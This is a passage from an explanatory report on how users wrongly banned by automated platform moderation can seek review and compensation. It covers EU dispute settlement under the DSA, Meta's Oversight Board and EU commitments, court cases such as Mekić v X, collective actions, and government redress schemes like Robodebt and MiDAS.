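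The average also combines platforms with different overturn rates. Reviewers overturned 25 of 56 bans on Facebook, 6 of 20 on Instagram and 14 of 56 on TikTok. If Facebook had sent more files and TikTok fewer, the overall rate would probably have been higher, even with no change in the accuracy of either platform's bans.

Outside review can work when the platform cooperates. In March 2025 a Romanian user challenged a TikTok ban for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post in May, and reviewers found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. They recommended restoring the post and removing the strike from the user's record, and TikTok told them it had done so.

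The Appeals Centre doesn't take cases about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation or copyright, so an EU resident accused of child abuse, as Ryan was, would have to find another body or go to court. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which began taking cases on 8 September, covers accounts that platforms suspended on the grounds of illegal content. This might include some accusations of child abuse, but anyone facing one should check with the body first.

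According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), the Centre received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions where it could review the content. Fraud and scams became its largest category of eligible disputes between April and September 2026. In the Centre's earlier report, reviewers had disagreed with platforms in 80% of the cases where a platform left up an alleged scam, so a larger share of such cases would raise the overall rate even if moderation had not got worse.

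Access to evidence improved only a little. The Appeals Centre noted some progress by Meta on account suspensions, but said users of all platforms often still couldn't get a meaningful outcome. It asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content over the year and received two.

### Whether platforms carry out decisions

User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, asks platforms what they did after its rulings. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in 2025 the content ended up as User Rights had recommended in about 90% of cases at TikTok and 13% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-writers work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and compliance advice. Both organisations have an interest in a busy dispute system, so an independent check of the figures would be useful.

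The measure also favors platforms because it counts the cases they won. If a body decided 60 cases for a platform and 40 for users, the platform could ignore all 40 rulings against it and still score 60%. Meta's 13% is therefore remarkably low.

A banned user would care more about how often people get what they asked for. User Rights also calculates this rate, counting both the rulings that platforms follow and the mistakes they correct as soon as the dispute begins. The rate was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. These figures combine posts with accounts, and complaints about removals with complaints about content left up, so they aren't the odds of recovering an account. But they suggest that a user's chances depend heavily on which company banned them.

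User Rights also reports that it found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But where it expected the platform to supply the restricted content, 66% of its decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. The platforms' assessment failed a substantive legal review in 72.1% of cases, which is a better guide to their accuracy, although it covers only decisions that people chose to dispute.

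Early correction may help users more than a formal ruling. A user whose account is restored before a ruling doesn't have to worry about whether the platform will comply with one. User Rights shows the user's explanation to the platform at the start and invites it to reconsider. This settled 35.8% of completed cases overall, but more than half of those at one platform and about 2% at another. The Appeals Centre has introduced a similar step.

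Article 24 of the law requires platforms to publish the number of disputes they faced, the outcomes, the time taken, and the share of decisions they implemented, which should make compliance easier to check. But in November 2026, the Appeals Centre was still complaining that it was hard to see whether platforms had implemented decisions.

### The platforms' side

Platforms have several reasons for sending so little. They sometimes tell the Appeals Centre that they can't find the content, although the Appeals Centre says users have supplied all the details that it and the platforms agreed were needed to identify it. Eder and colleagues accept that some firms struggle to trace a decision through separate internal systems. An Austrian body said that a complicated process for connecting platforms to its service hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. A Hungarian body had technical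 problems all year with its link to the platform it dealt with most.

These are real difficulties, but large firms have had time to solve them. If a platform can't find the post that led to a ban, it will also struggle to review that ban properly itself.

A more serious disagreement is about which decisions Article 21 covers. Some platforms argue that it doesn't cover bans for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules. The Appeals Centre disagrees, and the text supports its reading, because Article 20 expressly lists account suspensions and Article 21 covers the same decisions.

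The platforms do have a point about the evidence, because a ban for repeated violations can't be judged from the last post alone. Suppose a platform bans people at five strikes. If the fifth strike was right but the second was wrong, the user should have had only four and kept the account. A reviewer who sees only the last post will uphold the ban. Reviewers need the whole list of strikes and the content behind each one, which is more than the Appeals Centre currently asks for.

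Many disputes are also ineligible. User Rights found 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21. The Hungarian body rejected complaints from people who lost their accounts after hackers broke in, because it could not identify a distinct decision to challenge. The Act covers bans based on the user's content, so a firm that closes an account because it suspects a hijacker or a bot can argue that the Act doesn't cover its decision.

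Fees are another problem. Outside review was meant to push platforms to moderate better, but Sullivan and colleagues argue that the current fees encourage quantity instead, because platforms pay whether they win or lose.

Suppose a platform faces 1,000 disputes at a made-up fee of €100 each. If it paid only when it lost, reducing the share of cases it loses from 60% to 30% would save it €30,000. If it pays every time, the same improvement saves nothing unless fewer people complain. A body that receives a fee for every case also has a reason to attract as many as it can. The Act limits this by capping fees at the body's costs, and Sullivan and colleagues call for empirical study of the problem. But making users pay when they lose would be a poor solution, since it would deter people who have lost their income along with their account.

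External review will remain small compared with the 165 million decisions that users have appealed to the platforms themselves. It can do the most good if platforms start a lookback review when a ruling exposes a faulty classifier.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

Meta also has its own outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which it set up to rule on difficult moderation decisions around the world. In June 2026 the Board decided its first case about a permanently disabled account. Meta itself had referred the case. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face.

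The Board upheld the ban. It found that the posts were credible threats, that the user had ignored repeated warnings, and that no milder measure would have protected the journalist. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. The Board reviewed the user's full record, which the Appeals Centre rarely gets to see.

Most of the more than 750 public comments came from people who said that they didn't understand why Meta had banned them or that its reason was wrong. Many said it had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Some had been unable to appeal, and others had received a rejection within moments. The comments don't prove that the bans were wrongful, but the Board said they were consistent with the countless complaints its members had received since 2020.

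The Board can't take those complaints as cases because its charter doesn't let users appeal disabled accounts to it. Meta chose which account the Board reviewed and picked one with a strong case for a ban, so the decision didn't test how Meta treats people it has banned by mistake.

The Board used the case to criticise the wider system. It found that Meta's public pages contradict each other, because one lists a 30-day restriction after five strikes and another after ten. Meta also told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its policies. The only step before a permanent ban is to block the user from broadcasting live, which many people never do. The Board suggested a period in which the user could read but not post.

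It then set out principles for Meta and other platforms:

- Publish clear rules on which violations lead to an immediate ban, which lead to strikes, and how many strikes end in a ban.
- Tell the user which rule they broke and what part automation or a government request played, and keep that information available after the account closes.
- Let users explain their appeal in writing, and give priority to human review in borderline cases.
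- Publish the number of bans under each rule, with breakdowns by region and language.
- Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.

The Board warned against running appeals through the same automated process and "expecting different results with the same inputs". This matters most when a single violation leads to a ban, because someone can lose their whole account over one false match. But the Board issued no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, and Meta has no duty to adopt the principles.

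### What Meta has promised in the EU

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users couldn't explain why they disagreed or supply evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denied breaking the law and said it had changed its appeals tools since the Digital Services Act came into force, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

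Meta then offered commitments, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026. The company has four months to carry them out, until the end of March 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists two changes for people who appeal:

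- Meta will add a text box in which they can explain their complaint.
- It will let them attach up to three files as evidence.

The other changes are for people who report illegal content, and do not help anyone recover an account. They will reach the reporting tool within two clicks rather than 11 to 20, choose from common categories instead of giving a legal explanation, and find some details already filled in. Meta will also separate these reports from complaints about its own rules and remove manipulative wording, such as prompts to consult a lawyer first.

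The text box and attachments that Meta has promised could help some people a great deal. The user whose copyright complaints had been withdrawn could attach the retractions, if she were in the EU, and someone accused over a medical photo could attach a doctor's letter. But users should arguably have had these features since August 2023, when Article 20 began to apply to Facebook and Instagram, because it requires platforms to let users submit "adequately substantiated complaints".

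The evidence will help only if someone considers it. Martha Dimitratou's organisation, Repro Uncensored, documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the files and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press Meta for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Those demands seem right, since Mark's police report did not help him at Google.

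The Commission told netzpolitik.org that ending this part of its investigation did not mean it had found that Meta complied with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings, but in early December 2026 it had none open on Meta's content moderation or complaint routes.

### What a user in the UK can demand

The DSA protects people who live or are based in the EU, so Ryan, in London, could not use it. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives him weaker rights. It requires services that host users' content to run a complaints procedure that is easy to find and use, and to take appropriate action on complaints. People can complain if a service removes their content or bans them because it considers the content illegal. These duties took effect in March 2025, two months before Instagram banned Ryan.

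Whether they covered him depends on how Instagram classified the ban, because a service can remove people under its own terms without deciding that they did anything illegal. The Act's broader complaint duties cover bans that breach a service's terms, but they apply only to services that the regulator, Ofcom, has placed in its top category.

The Act does not set a deadline for answering an appeal, require a person to decide it, or entitle the user to an independent review like the one in Article 21. Ofcom does not rule on individual complaints, but in its codes of practice it asks services that reverse a decision to restore the user's earlier position as far as is appropriate and possible. It also asks services to take steps to stop automated moderation from removing the same content again, which would address one cause of the repeat bans described earlier.

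Approved organisations can also bring Ofcom a "super-complaint" about a problem that affects many users, such as serious harm to free expression. A super-complaint suits a mass error better than thousands of separate appeals, but would not by itself reopen anyone's account.

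## Claiming money for a wrongful decision

A successful appeal can restore an account, but it doesn't compensate the user for the weeks without it. Outside review in the EU doesn't guarantee compensation either, because the platform can ignore the result. Someone who wants money has to go to court unless the platform offers to pay.

### What firms offer

In January 2025 Discord permanently banned a wave of users for breaking its child safety rules. They had apparently only interacted with an announcement of a new costume in the game Marvel Rivals, which had set off Discord's filters. Discord admitted the mistake and emailed an apology with three free months of Nitro, its premium service, according to TechIssuesToday. At about $10 a month, the three months were worth roughly $30 to someone who would have bought Nitro anyway, and they cost Discord much less. Some recipients suspected the email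 was a scam until a Discord employee confirmed on Reddit that it was real.

Epic Games made a similar payment to a Fortnite player it had banned by mistake. EarlyGame's *Epic Games* (2025) reports that the company admitted the error and gave him 2,000 V-Bucks, the game's currency, worth less than $20.

Gifts like these arrive within days, and recipients don't have to prove a loss. But a flat gift gives the same amount to someone who missed an evening's chat and someone who lost a week's income, and the firm decides whether to give anything.

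The contract may also deny paying users a refund. X's 2023 terms, which the Amsterdam District Court (2024) quoted in a case described below, denied refunds to subscribers whose paid services X cancelled because it believed they had broken its rules. Meta and X have also long capped what they owe American users at $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever is greater. Under such a cap, the owner of a free account who lost $20,000 of business could recover at most $100.

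### What a European claimant must prove

European law gives a banned user three main grounds for claiming money: the contract with the platform, the DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Contract law is the simplest basis for a claim. The user has to show that the platform owed them a service, withheld it without a valid reason, and caused a loss. A consumer can also ask the court to disregard unfair terms, including some that limit the platform's liability. But many national laws allow little or no money for distress in contract claims.

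Article 54 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 54 Compensation*, lets users seek compensation for "any damage or loss" that a platform causes by breaching its duties under the Act. A mistaken ban isn't automatically a breach, because a platform can explain its decision properly, have a person consider the appeal promptly, and still get the answer wrong. The user would then have to argue that the platform had broken its more general duty to enforce its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately.

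Six months after the Act entered into force, the law firm Reed Smith explained that the user must also prove that the breach caused the loss, and must put a figure on it. This can make a claim much smaller. Suppose a shop loses €100 a day during a 60-day ban, and the platform never gave a reason. If a proper explanation would have let the owner win an appeal after 10 days, the missing explanation caused 50 days of loss, or €5,000. If the appeal would have failed, the missing explanation caused no loss. Reed Smith thought it particularly unclear whether Article 54 covers distress or damage to reputation.

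Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A firm may still automate such a decision where, for example, a contract with the person makes it necessary, but it must let the person obtain human review, give their side and contest the result. A token human signature might not exempt a firm from these duties. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

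Article 82 of the GDPR allows compensation for both financial and non-financial damage. According to CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR*, which analyses a March 2026 CJEU ruling, the claimant has to prove a breach, damage, and a causal link between them. Uncertainty about what a firm is doing with someone's data can count as damage, but the claim fails if the claimant's own choices were the real cause.

Negative feelings can also be grounds for compensation, as the CJEU held in a case against the German bank Quirin, but Arthur Cox's *A summary of 2025's key CJEU data protection judgments* describes the standard of proof as high. The claimant needs concrete evidence of the feelings and their consequences. A user whom a platform falsely accused of child abuse could perhaps supply medical records or messages written at the time, but someone who was merely annoyed for a week would struggle to provide such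 evidence.

### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, had been on X since 2008 and paid $9.68 a month for a premium account. In October 2023 he posted a criticism of a proposed EU law that would have had software scan private chats for child abuse images. X's software for detecting posts associated with child exploitation then restricted his account. His name stopped appearing as a suggestion, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow him no longer saw them in their timelines.

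X didn't tell him. He heard about it from other users, and when he wrote to ask, he received a standard reply. X's lawyers confirmed only in January 2024, after he had sued, that his post had triggered the restriction, that the post had broken no rule, and that X had lifted the restriction.

Mekić represented himself under the European Small Claims Procedure, a simplified process for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. He claimed $1.87 for the part of his subscription that covered the restriction, equivalent to just under six days' subscription. X argued that the case was too complicated for the procedure and that complying would cost it far more than €5,000. The court replied that what matters is the claim's value to the person bringing it.

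On 5 July 2024 the court ruled that X had broken its contract, and awarded Mekić the $1.87 and €162.43 in costs. X had relied on terms that let it withdraw paid services at any time, for any reason and without liability. The court held that those terms were unfair and did not bind him. It also rejected X's defence that it was trying to stop the spread of child abuse material. That aim was important but could not justify the restriction, because the post contained no such material. If other courts agree, a platform will not be able to escape a contract claim by showing that its software's mistake was unintentional.

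In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) called this, to his knowledge, the first damages award under the DSA, but the court based the payment on breach of contract. The court also found that X had failed to give the reasons the DSA requires. It refused to formally declare this because Mekić knew the reasons by then and had claimed no harm from not knowing them earlier. Leerssen points out that the case left open whether users who pay nothing can get damages, and whether a platform owes money for hiding a restriction that was justified.

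X was probably more worried by the orders that carried penalties than by the $1.87. The court gave X two weeks to provide Mekić with a proper point of contact, or pay €100 a day up to €100,000. In a parallel GDPR case, X had to explain the automated decision, including any "reputation scores" it had given him, or pay €4,000 a day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. X offered to share some of the information if Mekić signed a confidentiality agreement. He refused, and X asked the court to lift or reduce the penalties. Orders to explain a decision could help other claimants, because the company usually holds the evidence that software made the decision alone.

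### Accounts back, but little money

German courts have heard many such disputes, and the best-known rulings concern restoring deleted posts. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice decided two cases about posts on migrants that Facebook had deleted as hate speech. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021), the court accepted that Facebook could set stricter standards than the criminal law. But its terms had to promise to tell users about a removal afterwards and about a block beforehand, give the reason, let them respond, and then decide again. Because the terms promised none of this, they were invalid, and Facebook had to restore the posts. A user can therefore win without proving that the post was within the rules. Facebook's lawyer called hearing users beforehand "completely impractical".

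Munich's higher regional court was still applying those rulings in March 2026. OLG München's *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026) records an order to restore three posts and an account that a social network had disabled in September 2022. The network had since deleted the post that led to the ban, so nobody could check whether it broke the rules. The court held that the network had to prove it had good cause to end the contract, and that the missing evidence therefore counted against it. Platforms face no such consequence when they withhold content from dispute settlement bodies.

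The user waited almost three and a half years for this victory, and he had to pay 64% of the costs of the case because he lost or withdrew many of his other claims. The court also refused him €2,969.70 for lawyers' fees from before the lawsuit, because he did not say until days before the appeal hearing that he had paid them. It would not order the network to restore his connections to other accounts either, because he hadn't listed them. Few people keep such a list, but the court noted that he could have sued for that information first.

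In 2021, Facebook blocked a user in Schleswig-Holstein for 30 days over a comment on a local election, "The Germans are so sick. Germany is finished". It later accepted that the comment had broken no rule. The user claimed €50 a day in damages. heise online's *OLG Schleswig-Holstein* reports that the higher regional court agreed that the block was unlawful but awarded him nothing, because it did not consider the intrusion on his personal rights serious enough. The court also rejected his GDPR claim. Facebook did not have to delete its record of the block or reset the counter that tracked his violations, so the wrongful block could still bring him closer to a ban. The court allowed a further appeal.

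For the whole 30 days he would have received €1,500. Dresden's higher regional court awarded the same amount to each of four Instagram users in February 2026 because Meta had collected data about them through other companies' websites, according to Oberlandesgericht Dresden's *Meta Konzern zu Schadensersatz und Unterlassung verurteilt* (2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice had made data claims easier by treating loss of control over personal data as damage in itself. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports that the court confirmed this in November 2025, in a case about a music streaming service whose users' data had appeared on the darknet. A wrongly banned user would find it harder to claim loss of control, since the platform usually still holds the data and nobody else has it. It is odd that this route suits tracking better than a wrongful ban, because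 many people would rather be tracked than lose their account.

The largest award here went to Tom Vandendriessche, a right-wing Belgian politician whose Facebook page had its reach reduced by Meta from February to December 2021. In June 2024 the Court of Appeal in Ghent ordered Meta to pay him €27,279 for advertising costs and €500 for damage to his reputation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling regarding lawsuit alleging unlawful shadow ban on Facebook*. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* says the court found breaches of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, including the duty to tell people about them. The award for advertising was more than 50 times the award for reputation, which suggests that keeping invoices can help claimants recover more.

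Italian courts have gone further than the German ones for users who pay nothing. Albertini (2021), in *Responsabilità del social network per chiusura immotivata dell’account con distruzione dei dati*, analyses a Bologna ruling that held Facebook liable for closing an account without explanation and destroying the data. The court treated a "free" account as a contract with economic value, because users let Facebook exploit their data commercially in return. Razzante, in *Bannato e risarcito*, calls the compensation substantial. A Venice court instead ordered Facebook to reopen the profile of a man who had linked to an article denying the pandemic, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Facebook chiude il profilo di un utente no vax*.

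| Court | What the platform did | Damages | Other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna, 2021 | Closed an account and destroyed its data | "Substantial" | None reported |
| Ghent, 2024 | Hid a politician's page for about ten months | €27,779 | None reported |
| Amsterdam, 2024 | Hid a subscriber's account | $1.87 | Point of contact; costs of €162.43 |
| Schleswig-Holstein | Blocked a user for 30 days | None; €50 a day refused | No further block over a post without a hearing |
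| Munich, 2026 | Disabled an account | None at issue on appeal | Account and three posts restored |
| Frankfurt, 2026 | Disabled an influencer's account | None sought | Ban on keeping the account closed |

The Frankfurt case belongs to a newer line of rulings based on competition law, which limits how powerful firms may treat businesses that depend on them. In April 2025 Düsseldorf's higher regional court ruled against Meta for blocking the account of the Filmwerkstatt, a film association, without a proper reason. The association had recently posted a still from an Oscar-nominated film (Heuking, 2025). A Berlin court held in July 2025 that closing an account without first hearing from the user can be an abuse of market power, according to LHR's *Instagram account blocked*.

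In the Frankfurt case, the claimant had almost a million Instagram followers. Meta disabled her account on 28 April 2026, rejected her appeal two days later, then reactivated the account on 4 June and blocked it again within seconds for a different reason. On 14 July the higher regional court ordered Meta to stop blocking her account. It reasoned that she could not tell her followers where else to find her, and that she might lose them permanently if she had to wait for a full trial. LHR's *OLG Frankfurt* presents the case as a model for others, though LHR is the law firm that represented her. Still, the order came 11 weeks after Meta first disabled the account, compared with three and a half years in Munich, and Meta risks a fine of up to €250,000 if it disobeys. For a business that is still locked out, an urgent order is probably more useful than a claim for damages years later.

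### Destroyed data and the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, offers another ground for a claim. It makes the maker of a defective product liable for certain kinds of harm even if the maker was not careless. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the software runs on a user's device or in the cloud. The 1985 rules it replaces left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

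They also count the destruction or corruption of data as damage. If a faulty update to a photo app erased a family's pictures, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. The family would have to prove that the app was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But a court could order the maker to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if the maker did not.

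Most banned users will get no compensation under the directive. It protects only individuals, so UniSuper, the pension fund whose systems Google deleted, could not have claimed under it. It excludes data used for professional purposes, even if it is also used privately, which rules out a dress shop's customer records. Lost income alone, such as sales missed during a ban, isn't covered, and the directive isn't meant for breaches of privacy or discrimination. Data that the owner can recover for free, for instance from a backup, doesn't automatically count as a loss.

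Someone like Mark, whose family photos Google said it would delete, would have lost private data because of a deliberate decision about his account rather than a malfunction. His lawyers could argue that software which mistakes a medical photo for abuse is defective. Google could answer that its storage worked as designed and that its staff had confirmed the decision. Courts have not yet settled the question.

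### Why most American ban claims fail

In the United States, a banned user who sues a platform must first overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have applied it to removals as well as to posts left up, because they consider deciding what to carry part of a publisher's work. Another part protects platforms that act in good faith to remove material they consider objectionable.

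*Murphy v. Twitter*, which a California appeals court decided in 2021, shows how broad this protection is. Twitter had permanently suspended the writer Meghan Murphy over posts about transgender people. She argued that Twitter had changed its rules without proper notice, applied them to her retroactively and broken its contract. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims because they all challenged Twitter's decision not to carry her posts.

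Even if Section 230 doesn't block a user's claim, the contract can, because it typically lets the platform close an account for any reason or none. In Europe a court can strike out such a term as unfair to consumers, as in Mekić's case, but American courts usually enforce it. The US constitutional right to free speech doesn't help either, because it restrains the government, not private companies.

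Some claims survive, including those based on a platform's own promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court let users sue over Meta's alleged promise to act against fraudulent advertisements. A banned user would therefore do best to rely on something specific, such as a refund policy, advertising income already earned, or a support worker's assurance that the firm would keep the data. If a false copyright complaint caused the ban, the user can sue the person who made it, provided that person knew it was false.

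A false accusation may also be defamatory, and Section 230 doesn't protect a firm's own statements. But a defamation claim requires the firm to have told someone else, and most ban notices go only to the user. Federal law also shields firms that report suspected child abuse to the national clearinghouse, unless they act with malice or recklessness. Given these obstacles, Mark's decision not to spend $7,000 on suing Google seems sensible.

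### The duty to correct a credit report

American law is much stricter about another kind of automated judgement, the credit report. Credit bureaus collect records about people's debts and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, they must follow reasonable procedures to make those reports as accurate as possible. If someone disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate for free, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify. The consumer can also have the bureau send the correction to those who recently received the report.

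This last duty would have helped Jennifer Watkins, whose account Google restored while its report about her son's video stayed with the clearinghouse. The rule on unverifiable entries is just as valuable. A credit bureau has to remove a debt it can't verify, but a platform can keep a user banned even after losing the post that led to the ban.

A bureau that breaks these rules carelessly owes the consumer their actual losses and legal fees. If it breaks them wilfully, the consumer can instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving how much they lost, and a court may add punitive damages.

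*TransUnion v. Ramirez* tested how far the right to claim money extends when software makes the same mistake about thousands of people. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and TransUnion, one of the three big credit bureaus, reported that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The dealer refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, not dates of birth or anything else.

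Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert on their files. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 under the Act and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the total from more than $60 million to about $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that only 1,853 of them could recover damages for TransUnion's careless matching. They were the ones whose reports TransUnion had sent to a business during the seven months the case covered.

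The remaining 6,332 people, 77% of the class, had the same false alert, but it had stayed in TransUnion's files. The majority compared this to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. They held that a person without a concrete injury can't sue for damages in a federal court, even if Congress has given them a right to. Justice Clarence Thomas replied for the dissenters that TransUnion had broken its duty to handle each person's file carefully, and that such a breach had always been enough to bring a case.

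The majority's rule makes some sense, since an alert that nobody saw had not yet stopped anyone from buying a car. But it also makes compensation depend on luck, because two people with identical false alerts are treated differently if only one of them applied for a loan that spring. For victims of automated moderation, the ruling matters most when the damage is hidden. Losing an account is a concrete injury, but having a false risk score that no one has acted on probably isn't, so the person would have to wait until the score harmed them to claim compensation.

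### Why small losses go unpaid

Suppose a faulty classifier locks 100,000 people out of their accounts and each loses €50. The total harm is €5 million. If 1% of them claim and 60% of those win, the firm pays

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 × €50 = €30,000,

or 0.6% of the harm it caused.

The 99% who don't claim may be acting rationally. A claim with a 60% chance of winning €50 is worth €30 on average, so it isn't worth bringing if it takes two hours and the person values their time at more than €15 an hour. Mekić sued to establish a principle, which most people don't have time to do. He spent 87 times as much on travel, the court fee and postage as he won in damages, counting a euro as equal to a dollar and leaving out the value of his own work.

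This also weakens the firm's reason to prevent the error. Suppose €200,000 of extra testing would have caught the fault. It would have saved users €5 million, but saved the firm only €30,000 in compensation. To bear the full cost of its mistake, the firm would have to pay each of the 600 successful claimants about €8,333, or 167 times their loss. No European court is likely to award that. Fixed minimum sums, like the $100 in American credit law, close only a small part of the gap.

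### Collective actions

One solution is for the 100,000 people to combine their claims. The same fault harmed them all, so a court could examine the software once instead of 100,000 times, and €5 million is enough to pay for good lawyers and technical experts.

Since June 2023 an EU directive on representative actions has required every member state to let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including for breaches of the DSA and the GDPR. How many people benefit depends heavily on whether victims have to sign up. With the same 60% chance of success, the firm in the example can expect to pay:

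- €30,000 if 1% of victims sue individually
- €150,000 if 5% of them sign up to a joint claim
- €3 million if the case covers everyone who doesn't opt out

Countries may choose between the last two systems. The Netherlands generally includes its residents unless they opt out, while Germany requires people to register.

After a group wins its case, someone still has to distribute the money. If victims must fill in a form to be paid and only 10% do so, just €500,000 of a €5 million award reaches them. It would be better for the firm to use its own records to pay everyone automatically, which requires the kind of lookback review described earlier. Even if a company that funded the case took a quarter of the award, each person would get €37.50 without doing anything.

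Unequal losses are a harder problem. One person might lose nothing from a ban while another loses their livelihood, and a court that has to examine each loss separately would again have 100,000 cases to hear. Paying everyone a standard sum avoids this, though it gives some people too much and others too little. Governments have used fixed sums to repay very large groups. People with large losses should be able to leave the group and sue for the full amount.

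Collective actions have already changed how platforms work. In October 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won an order against Meta over how hard it was to choose, and keep, a Facebook or Instagram feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Baneke, Mandrescu and Wolters (2025) describe this as the first successful collective civil claim under the DSA in the Netherlands. Meta appealed, but it changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). The case was about design, not compensation. To win money for thousands of wrongly banned users, a group would also have to prove their losses.

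American class actions have a longer record but face more obstacles. Many consumer contracts require users to take disputes to private arbitration individually, and the Supreme Court has generally enforced such clauses since 2011. After *Ramirez*, a federal court also can't award damages to class members who suffered no concrete harm.

Critics of collective actions point out that lawyers and funders can take much of the money, and that a firm facing a claim for €5 million may settle even if it did nothing wrong. Both are real problems, and judges should review fees and settlements closely. But in the example, where victims have to sue one by one, 99.4% of the harm goes uncompensated.

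### Would platforms moderate too little?

The most serious objection to paying wrongly banned users is that platforms would respond by leaving dangerous accounts open. Suppose software flags 1,000 accounts for running scams. Scammers own 800 of them and would each cost other users €100, while innocent people own the other 200 and would each lose €50 if banned. Banning all 1,000 accounts would do €10,000 of harm and leaving them all open would do €80,000, so a platform that can't tell the scammers from the innocent users should ban them all.

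If the platform has to pay for wrongful bans but not for scams, banning costs it €10,000 and doing nothing costs it nothing, so a platform that cared only about its legal bills would leave 800 scammers in business. The argument is strongest in the United States, because Section 230 generally protects platforms from claims over what their users post. Congress passed that law partly in response to a ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for users' posts because it moderated them, which gave other services a reason not to moderate at all. The pressure is more balanced in the EU, where a platform can become liable for illegal content that it knows about and fails to remove.

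But the objection applies mainly to liability for the first mistake. Credit law suggests making firms liable instead for how they respond when someone disputes a decision. A platform could ban all 1,000 accounts at once and owe money only to the innocent users it kept out for more than, say, two weeks. It could still act quickly against scammers, and it would have a reason to read appeals.

A platform could still avoid paying by granting every appeal, but that would reopen scammers' accounts too. Regulators would therefore have to check samples of both the accounts it reopened and those it kept closed. A duty to investigate also doesn't guarantee a good investigation, and many Americans complain that credit bureaus brush off their disputes. Still, the bureaus have worked under such a duty for more than 50 years, and it hasn't stopped them from reporting bad debts. Meta has rejected some appeals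 within minutes, so a platform could hardly argue that a two-week deadline left it no time to investigate.

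## Repaying whole groups of people

Courts could not hear hundreds of thousands of claims like Mekić's one at a time. When a government's software harms that many people, the government usually needs a **redress scheme**, a programme that repays or compensates a whole group under common rules. Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the US state of Michigan have each run one. All four had to stop the harm, find the victims, refund them, compensate them and let somebody check the result.

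### How the four errors happened

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with figures from the tax office. The software took a person's income over a longer period and divided it evenly among the fortnights. If the result didn't match what the person had reported, they had to explain the difference or accept a debt.

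Suppose, with simplified rules, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and that recipients can earn A$100 before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while on benefits and correctly receives

13 × 550 = A$7,150.

The software spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and concludes that she earned A$1,000 in each. On that income, her benefit would have been

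550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100 a fortnight,

so the software calculates a debt of

13 × (550 − 100) = A$5,850.

She owes nothing. Averaging would have worked if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement said this should have been "obvious" to the government.

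Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it launched in October 2013. MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings evenly across a quarter, then treat the mismatch with their weekly claims as a sign of fraud. It sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't reply in time, the system could issue a fraud finding without anyone reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so a false overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest.

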